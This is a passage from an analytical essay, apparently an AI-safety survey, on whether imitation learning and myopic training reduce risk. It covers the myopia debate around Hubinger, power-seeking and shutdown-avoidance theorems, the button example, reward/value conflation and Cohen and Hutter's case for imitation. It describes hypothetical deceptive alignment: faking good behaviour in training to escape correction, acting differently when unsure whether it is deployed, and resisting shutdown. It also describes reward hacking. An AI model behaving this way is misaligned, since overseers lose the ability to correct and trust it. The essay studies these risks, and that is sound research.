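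The A-B-C world shows why a learner's starting point matters. Suppose a learner keeps a separate entry for each state and has learned by exploring to recover in C. It is then trained to clone the planner, whose demonstrations cover only A and B. Its entry for C doesn't change, so it would still recover there. A blank learner cloned from the same demonstrations ends up with the same entries for A and B but none for C. Tests in A and B would not distinguish the two learners.

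A fresh imitator therefore looks safer than one built from a model that already has unwanted abilities. This agrees with the calculation for subliminal learning, in which a trait passed from teacher to student because they shared starting weights. But the model that Lee and colleagues' student copied had already stopped using the unwanted capability. If a planner needs an ability to choose the actions it demonstrates, the student may have to develop that ability to match them. Leela's training targets contained only the search's visit counts, not its calculations, yet the network seems to have learned to look ahead. Lee and colleagues also studied capabilities, not goals, so their result doesn't show whether a student would inherit a goal that its source conceals.

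### Models of the world

Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead by experimenting on one network. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved that any agent capable enough across a wide enough range of goals must have learned a *world model*, meaning information that can be used to predict the results of its actions.

The A-B-C world gives a simplified version of the reasoning. Suppose an observer doesn't know what the actions do, and an agent in B can carry out any instruction. When told to get to C, the agent slips, so the observer learns that slipping leads to C. When told to get to C and back to B, the agent slips and then recovers, which shows what recovering does. After enough instructions, the observer can write down the result of every action, so the agent's choices must have contained that information.

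The same approach recovers probabilities when outcomes are random. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability q that an action works. The agent must choose between two goals, that the action will work more than k times in 100 tries or that it will work at most k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so as k increases it switches from the first to the second close to k = 100q. If it switches at 70, q is within about 0.01 of 0.7. The estimate is rougher if the agent sometimes chooses the less likely goal, and more precise with a longer series of tries.

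This argument requires many goals. The planner in the A-B-C world has only one objective, and an observer who sees it build in A can infer only that B is worth more than 1/0.9 = 1.11. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) summarizes the theorem's condition as the ability to generalize across a broad enough range of tasks. A chess network whose only goal is to find the best move doesn't meet this condition, however strong it is, and neither does an imitator of any planner with a single fixed objective. The theorem could apply to a language model that has learned from many people with different aims, provided it can pursue those aims successfully when asked.

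The lookup table remains a problem for the theorem, because an observer could recover the same probabilities from a long enough list of the right action for every combination of goal and state. Saying that an agent "contains" a world model therefore means that one can extract the model from its choices, whether or not the agent consults anything like a model when it chooses. Richens and colleagues note that an agent's activations determine its choices, so the activations must also encode the world model. This gives researchers a reason to look for a world model inside networks, but it doesn't settle how the agent uses it.

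### Look-ahead without far-sighted goals

Finding look-ahead inside a network doesn't show what the network uses it for. Working out where the rook will land helps Leela's network predict how the search divided its visits among moves, and it would help just as much if the network were trying to win. In both cases the calculation affects the choice of move, so patching would identify the same square and a probe would decode the same follow-up move.

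Separating the two would require positions in which the search chooses a losing move and the network's look-ahead finds a winning one. A network that predicts the search should play the losing move, while one that optimizes for winning should avoid it. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz ran such a test. The result could be hard to interpret, because a network may make a mistake in an unusual position.

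The puzzles that Leela's network solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong come closest to such a test, and they support neither description well. The search would have played the winning move, so the network wasn't predicting the search accurately. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network also rated its position better after the winning move than after the move it chose. But it produces those ratings only when it receives the resulting positions as new inputs, so they don't show that it had this information when it chose its move. A mixture of look-ahead and habit fits the evidence better than a single consistent aim.

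Goals that extend beyond a single game or line of text would be harder still to find. Rhymes are convenient to study because researchers know which word to trace backward from, but Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal may not produce any one word that reveals it. Researchers would instead have to find the pattern of activations that corresponds to a behavior, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion, and then trace what caused it. Hanna and Ameisen think this is possible in principle. They found little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models, but models of up to 14 billion parameters are small by current standards, and planning ability was increasing with size. So far, researchers have arguments about whether far-sighted goals tend to come with that ability, but no comparable measurements.

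## Arguments about whether the differences make imitation safer

Nobody can yet measure whether a trained network has far-sighted goals, so arguments about safety rely mostly on reasoning about what training rewards and what the copied system would do. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Hubinger, 2021) proposes a plan that depends on imitation being safer than direct optimization. The plan starts with a kind of agent that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never deceive them. Hubinger's best guess was a myopic agent, which cares only about its next action, and his main example was an agent that tries at each step to give the answer HCH would give. Developers would then need a way to check that a model is this kind of agent and a training method that keeps it that way. Ordinary testing could find the remaining faults, because a model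 that never deceives wouldn't behave well just for the test.

### The dilemma about copying

AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that designing a machine that has to work in the physical world for days is itself far-sighted work, whatever the parts of the system doing it look like. Turner gave the example of someone who always reaches the store, although either of two roads there may be closed. That person must somehow respond to which road is closed. Hubinger agreed that hard long-range problems need long-range reasoning. His imitator would do as much of it as necessary, but only to work out which action HCH would choose.

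A commenter called dxu, who was arguing for Yudkowsky's view without necessarily sharing it, turned this into a dilemma. An imitator that copies a far-sighted process closely will also copy any deception the process would use, while one that copies too loosely to pick up the deception will probably miss the planning that made the process worth copying. dxu reasoned that deception is one of the many strategies that planning produces. A filter that removed the unwanted strategies and kept the others would have to contain a lot of information about human values.

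Hubinger called the point about close copies obviously true, and the error bounds support it, since a good imitator causes any kind of event about as often as the planner it copies. The point about loose copies is less certain. Chess networks have copied much of Stockfish's skill without learning to deceive, because deceiving a supervisor doesn't help to win a chess game. Skill and dishonesty go together only in tasks where dishonesty is useful. But Yudkowsky had in mind plans that change the world while people might interfere. Dishonesty would often be useful in those plans, and chess can't show whether an imitator could copy the skill without it.

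Hubinger's solution was to imitate only targets that wouldn't deceive anyone. The safe and capable targets he had in mind, such as HCH, are far too slow to run directly. dxu asked what myopia adds if the target is already safe. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, suggested that HCH is an idea, and that turning it into a working system requires training, which may introduce goals that HCH doesn't have. On this reading, the purpose of myopia is to keep training from adding dangers. The learner that went left 81% of the time to reach predictable states is a small example of such an addition, since its target went left only half the time.

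Edouard Harris restated the discussion with the example of a trusted, intelligent man called Bob. If people could simulate Bob's brain at a million times normal speed, they could give him a million subjective years to work out how to make AI safe. Since they can't, they might train a model to act like Bob and run the model faster. Harris saw myopia as a patch to keep copying from introducing new risks. The copy would still plan as Bob does, so the plan would depend on finding a Bob who deserves that much trust.

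Yudkowsky replied that the main problem is the quality of the copy. He said imitated Bobs would be imperfect and would kill people if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. The earlier bounds show why scale matters. If the copy does something Bob would never do on one day in 10,000, it would do so on about 36,500 days in a million years. Most of those days might be harmless, but any of them could lead the copy into situations that Bob's demonstrations never covered.

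Hubinger accepted this as an objection to plain imitation. He thought a model trained only to behave like Bob would probably have some other goal that happens to produce Bob-like behavior. Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do HCH's planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that ordinary training would probably not produce the agent he wanted, which is why his plan also includes checking the model's internal structure. He thought developing this check would likely be the hardest step. Choosing a safe target therefore answers dxu's dilemma only in theory until someone can confirm that a model is trying only to copy the target.

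### When the target is an optimal planner

Hubinger's reply doesn't help if the target is an optimal planner for a flawed objective. Such a planner may do harm whenever harm raises its return, and avoiding shutdown raises the return for many objectives.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or walk to a room with three doors, each leading to a different place. It stays forever wherever it ends up, including the "off" state, and it maximizes average reward per step, so only the final state's reward matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to "off" and the three places in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18, or three quarters, the optimal agent avoids switching off. The ratio is three to one because swapping the reward of "off" with that of each place turns every arrangement that favors "off" into three that don't.

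*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share of such reward functions from one half to three quarters in a toy problem. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

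An imitator trained on the planner's demonstrations also walks to the room in those 18 arrangements. Its one-step loss doesn't prevent this, because the planner's actions, which it learns to copy, already avoid switching off. One-step training doesn't create this tendency by itself, since a learner that maximized random scores for the two actions would switch off half the time.

These results count reward functions, but designers don't choose reward functions at random, and they could give "off" the highest reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible, and it treats optimal policies separately from the policies that real training produces. So the three-quarters figure doesn't estimate how often real planners would resist shutdown. The results do show that a planner can avoid being switched off without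 a special drive to survive, and that a designer can't rule this out by choosing an objective that sounds harmless.

### Whether a one-step goal rules out deception

A deceptively aligned system gives something up now for a benefit later. Hubinger concluded that an agent whose goal concerns only its own next action has no reason to deceive, because it has nothing to gain later. He also argued that such an agent has no incentive to acquire more computing power to imitate HCH better, because its goal refers to the action itself and not to any resulting state of the world. He cited a proof by Turner that the general tendency to seek power disappears when goals concern sequences of actions and observations instead of states. This argument covers only the imitator's own goal. If the planner it copies has a goal about states, the actions it tries to match can still be power-seeking.

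Another commenter, TekhneMakre, distinguished five meanings of "myopic" and thought the argument conflated several. The table applies all five to the Leela chess network, which learned its moves mainly by imitating a search.

| Sense | The system is myopic if | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | training scores it only on the task in front of it | Yes, for its moves |
| Objective | computing the right answer requires no understanding of distant consequences | No, a search computes the answers |
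| Behavior | its actions don't successfully aim at distant results | No, its moves win games |
| Thought | its reasoning doesn't use distant consequences | No, at least in hard tactical positions |
| Values | it doesn't pursue particular distant results | Unknown |

Myopic cognition means myopia in values. TekhneMakre argued that a system whose objective and behavior aren't myopic will by default not think myopically either, that it will then by default lack myopic values, and that a system pursuing distant results is almost certain to be deceptive. Evan Hubinger accepted that capable imitators must understand long-range reasoning and would by default acquire long-range values, but denied that they must acquire such values. He asked how a model whose goal is to imitate him would end up deceiving anyone if he would never do so himself.

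TekhneMakre answered that having imitation as one's only goal is very unnatural, because a system that imitates a planner well has to organize its own thinking and work towards intermediate results, so it is already trying to do things other than imitate. Both sides agreed that training might push such a system from planning in order to predict to planning for its own ends, but they disagreed about how easily this would happen. The Leela network fits the steps of TekhneMakre's argument up to thought, but nobody has shown whether it fits the step to values.

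The post *Non-myopia stories* lists reasons that step might be easy. One is that a goal without a time limit can be simpler. A system trained to collect as many stamps as possible each day could learn to "maximize stamps", which is shorter than "maximize stamps until 11:59 pm today". Training that favors simple solutions might therefore produce the unlimited goal, even though it never rewards the system for stamps collected on later days.

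Another reason, which the post credits to Hubinger, is that a far-sighted goal might improve performance in training. Suppose the system cares only about blue stamps and understands that its trainers want all kinds. If it also cares only about today, it will pass up other stamps and score badly. If it cares about the future, it may collect every kind for now, so that training doesn't change it, and go after blue stamps later. Training that raises the daily score could therefore make the system care about the future instead of correcting its preference for blue stamps. The argument assumes that the system already understands its training, and that making it far-sighted is an easier change than giving it the right goal. There is little direct evidence for either assumption. If both hold, myopic training can produce deceptive alignment, because deception improves the score on each answer.

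### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Hubinger, gives a simple case where a one-step agent acts for the sake of the future. In each episode, the agent can press a button that gives it a reward of 1 but lowers the reward of the agent in the next episode by 10. Xu and Hubinger want an agent that always presses the button, because refraining, like deception, gives up reward now for more reward later.

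An agent that cares only about the current episode might still refrain, because it knows that a similar agent faced the same decision in the previous episode and probably reasoned the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. Treating one's own choice as evidence about the choices of similar reasoners is called *superrationality*. If the agent believes that its predecessor made the same choice with probability c, pressing is worth 1 − 10c on average and refraining is worth −10(1 − c). Refraining is better whenever c is above 0.55, so the two agents needn't be closely similar.

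An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes. It would press, because the previous episode is already over and pressing adds 1 either way.

Causal reasoning may not be enough if the agent doesn't know when it is acting. In another version, pressing gives 1 now but reduces the reward of every agent after time step 1,000 by 10. An agent that doesn't know the time step refrains if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, because it would then lose the 10 itself. Likewise, a model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively because it could be in either.

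The goal also matters. An agent whose one-step goal is not to press the button would refrain without caring about the future. Xu and Hubinger note that every sequence of actions fits some one-step goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic cannot guarantee that it is safe. They thought training was unlikely to produce the dangerous one-step goals, such as doing well in training.

*Non-myopia stories* points out that myopic training selects against trades of this kind whenever they lower the current reward. A learner that refrains gets 1 less reward per episode than one that presses, with no compensating credit from training. This protection ends when training ends, and it doesn't apply if the trade also raises the current reward. It can also fail even when the agent does no reasoning, as it did for some of Krueger and colleagues' one-step Q-learners.

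Xu and Hubinger suggested giving agents a deliberately limited decision theory that rejects all such trades. Causal decision theory does part of this, but an agent that uses it has a reason to change itself into one that makes the trades. As a proof of concept, Hubinger cited a variant called LCDT, in which the agent reasons as if its choices had no effect on other agents. He found it somewhat unnatural and expected the final solution to look different. Joe Collman doubted that such an agent would be useful, because it would have to simulate people to predict HCH and would reason badly about any agent inside its own simulation. The button example thus shows that a one-step goal prevents deception only if the agent also has a suitable way of making decisions, which ordinary training doesn't specify. It doesn't show that one-step imitators will deceive.

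### Small errors in approval and in reward

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Ngo in 2020 that myopic training probably wouldn't produce myopic cognition. He instead defended myopic training by arguing that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behavior optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards favor seeking resources and avoiding shutdown, but an approval score favors these only if the overseer thinks they are right. In one well-known case, a simulated boat that earned points for hitting targets along a race course learned to go in circles and hit the same ones repeatedly, which a person scoring each action would not have approved of.

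Shah is right in the A-B-C world with γ = 0.9. Suppose an error adds 1.1 to the reward for recovering in C. Slipping from B to C and recovering takes two steps and earns 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 after discounting, so repeating this loop forever is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.21 from B, more than the 5 for going left. A direct optimizer therefore keeps looping, and its true return falls from 4.5 to 0. If the error instead adds 1.1 to the approval score for recovering, that score rises from 4.5 to 5.6, but the scores in B are still 5 for going left and 4.05 for slipping. The approval-trained learner goes left and loses nothing, because its training doesn't reward it for reaching a state where a score is too high.

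Ngo replied that the error is usually in the process that produces the scores. If the overseer scores actions by predicting their consequences and mistakenly believes that recovering earns 1.1, the score for slipping becomes 5.21, and the approval-trained learner also loops forever. In Ngo's own example, the supervisor approves actions that will lead to more berries, and the agent learns to acquire power because this really does lead to more berries. Shah replied that the supervisor would see the agent taking over the world to get berries and disapprove. Ngo answered that a supervisor who can see this can also penalize it in the reward.

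Turner sided with Shah. He argued that a dangerous plan could succeed under approval only if many nearly independent judgments all favored it. Ngo thought the judgments would be far from independent, because they all depend on the supervisor's opinion of where the plan leads. If an agent can make the supervisor overrate the plan's outcome, every step of the plan gets a higher score.

In the worst case, neither kind of feedback is safer. If every approval score is within e of Q*, the Q* value of the highest-scoring action is at most 2e below that of the best action, so the learner loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in return. If every reward is within e of the correct one, the return of any policy is off by at most e/(1 − γ), so optimizing the wrong rewards also loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). Shah's claim therefore depends on what human errors are like. He believed that people mostly judge actions by habits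 and rules of thumb rather than by predicting outcomes, and that they are better at scoring actions than at specifying rewards. For most of the discussion he also assumed that the overseer is more capable than the agent, perhaps because it has AI help. He agreed that one-step training is probably not much better than ordinary reinforcement learning if the agent is more capable.

Demski wanted a definition of myopic training that would make Shah's claim true, and didn't find one. Imitating HCH shows the difficulty. Each error would do limited damage if errors affected HCH's answers independently, but the answers depend on other answers, so a wrong conclusion about human values could spread to many of them. A one-step loss doesn't prevent this, because the error is already in the answers being imitated.

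### Values given as rewards

Overseers often approve an action because of where they predict it will lead, which makes their approval closer to a value than to a reward. A long-horizon optimizer that treats such approval as a reward can go badly wrong. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an agent usually waits in a common state, which gives no reward. At each step, an attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

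With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a round trip takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. Staying in the intermediate state forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result, but this state has a high value because the goal is only a step away. If the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has a value of 16.8 and the goal 18.9. If someone uses these values as rewards, staying in the intermediate state earns 16.8 per step and the round trip earns only (16.8 + 18.9)/17 = 2.1, so the optimizer stays in the intermediate state forever.

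This can also happen when the reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value. With these numbers, a weight of about 13% on the value is enough. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed positive weight on the value, an optimizer gets the worst average reward if M is large enough and ε small enough.

A one-step learner given the same values would act correctly. From the intermediate state, it compares 16.8 for staying with 18.9 for moving, and moves to the goal. It has no reason to stay and collect 16.8 at every step, because it optimizes only the next score. This example is the best support for Shah's asymmetry, since the feedback is identical and only the optimization horizon differs.

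The mistake can arise from ordinary methods. Developers often learn a reward from people's choices between short recordings of behavior, assuming that people judge only the rewards in the recording. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider how promising the final situation is, and always compare single steps from the same starting state, the learned reward is the value plus a constant. They see something similar in a 2018 Atari experiment, where an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also describe how the mistake could make a system avoid shutdown. If people want it to shut down and its learned reward is high for steps towards shutting down, it could stay on to keep collecting that reward.

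The result is limited evidence about real systems. Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation, an exact mixture of reward and value, is probably too restrictive for real settings. The error can also be avoided in principle. The *advantage* of an action is the negative of its shortfall, and by the earlier formula for the return, a planner that uses the advantage as its reward keeps the same optimal policies. Ngo's formula also avoids the error, by subtracting the discounted best score in the next state. However, Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

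An imitator avoids the problem because its labels are actions, so it has no number to collect repeatedly. If the planner leaves the intermediate state, the imitator learns to leave too. However, if the planner was trained on values mistaken for rewards, it stays in the intermediate state in its demonstrations, and the imitator does the same.

### Copying people

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the most confident case for imitation, though only for imitation of humans. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from humans, so any argument that it would end up behaving so differently from them needs careful support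 at every step.

The Hellinger bound supports this for episodes like the demonstrations. But the history that Cohen and Hutter appeal to covers only people who had no chance of total control, so it is little evidence of what a person would do with abilities that nobody has ever had, or how a model would continue a person's behavior in that situation. The claim that few people would choose extinction is a stronger premise, because it doesn't depend on anyone having had the chance.

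Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitators of humans could still cause extinction. In most of these arguments, some part of the imitator pursues its own goals. The table also covers whether each reply would still work if the imitator copied a non-human planner.

| Argument | Reply | Works for other targets? |
|---|---|---|
| To predict well, the imitator needs a part that directs its attention, and this part would seize resources for better predictions | That part has only ever seen its choices affect the computation, so it has no reason to model effects on the outside world | Yes |
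| The imitator might believe that distant intelligent beings produced its data and will insert harmful "mistakes" | An explanation without those beings is simpler | Yes |
| "Do X optimally" is simpler than "do X as a person would", so the imitator learns the former | People never plan optimally in this sense, and a capable predictor can tell the difference | No |
| The imitator believes it is in a story about an AI that takes over the world | A human author couldn't write a plan that really works | No |
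| Simulating human planning requires a planner, which would seek control | Human planning isn't ruthless optimization, and computing a plan doesn't carry it out | Partly |
| A hidden part imitates well during training in order to act differently later | The part needn't believe in a world beyond its computation, and training would wear it away | Yes |

The reply about hidden parts is the most relevant to deceptive alignment. Suppose one part of a network imitates and another secretly controls whether the imitation is output. During training, the controlling part must always let the imitation through, so a constant could do the same thing. Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace that part with something simpler or to reuse its parameters for better imitation. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the design of the network, since parts that share parameters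 are harder to separate.

The evidence on unlearning is a reason for caution because abilities that a network no longer shows can survive inside it. But those experiments concerned suppressed knowledge rather than a hidden planner, and they don't show how long an unused ability would last. Cohen and Hutter also criticize how people use the original 2019 argument for deceptive alignment, whose examples came from reinforcement learning. They don't think examples about one algorithm can establish a claim about another.

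Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) are less confident about systems that mix imitation with direct optimization, such as language models trained by reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty for moving away from an imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, they argue that the penalty becomes unreliable when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which considers several explanations of the data and weights them by their probability. In an unfamiliar situation, such a predictor may give a probability of 0.01 to an action that the person being imitated would never take. An agent that always takes that action gets a penalty of only log 100 ≈ 4.6, while a penalty based on the person's real policy would be infinite. A large enough reward can outweigh the smaller penalty.

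An imitator can be safe to run on its own and still be a weak constraint on a system that optimizes against it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* therefore proposes penalizing departures from a more pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a substantial probability only if every sufficiently plausible explanation of the person's behavior does. The system then avoids what the person *might* never do, rather than only what they *would* never do. But sometimes no policy stays close to such an imitator. In the extreme case, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, and the system has to ask for help.

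### Copying planners that aren't people

Cohen and Hutter's main argument depends on its target being safe, and an optimal planner for a flawed objective might not be. In the example with three doors, a planner avoids shutdown for three quarters of the reward arrangements, and so does a system indistinguishable from it. The reply that people never plan optimally also fails here, because "do X optimally" correctly describes the data. A planner that knows how to take control could demonstrate a plan that works, which a human author can't. The replies about hidden parts still apply, so imitation might be no more dangerous than its target, but that is reassuring only if the target is safe.

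Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to treat imitation learners differently from agents that plan over the long term, and to restrict the spread of the long-term planners. A clone of a long-term planner belongs in both groups, since it is trained by imitation but behaves like a long-term planner. Mild cases are already common, because developers train terminal agents on recorded runs of stronger models, which may have been trained with reinforcement learning. A rule that exempted every system trained with a one-step loss would exempt these agents too. A rule based on Cohen and Hutter's reasoning would have to take into account who or what produced the demonstrations.
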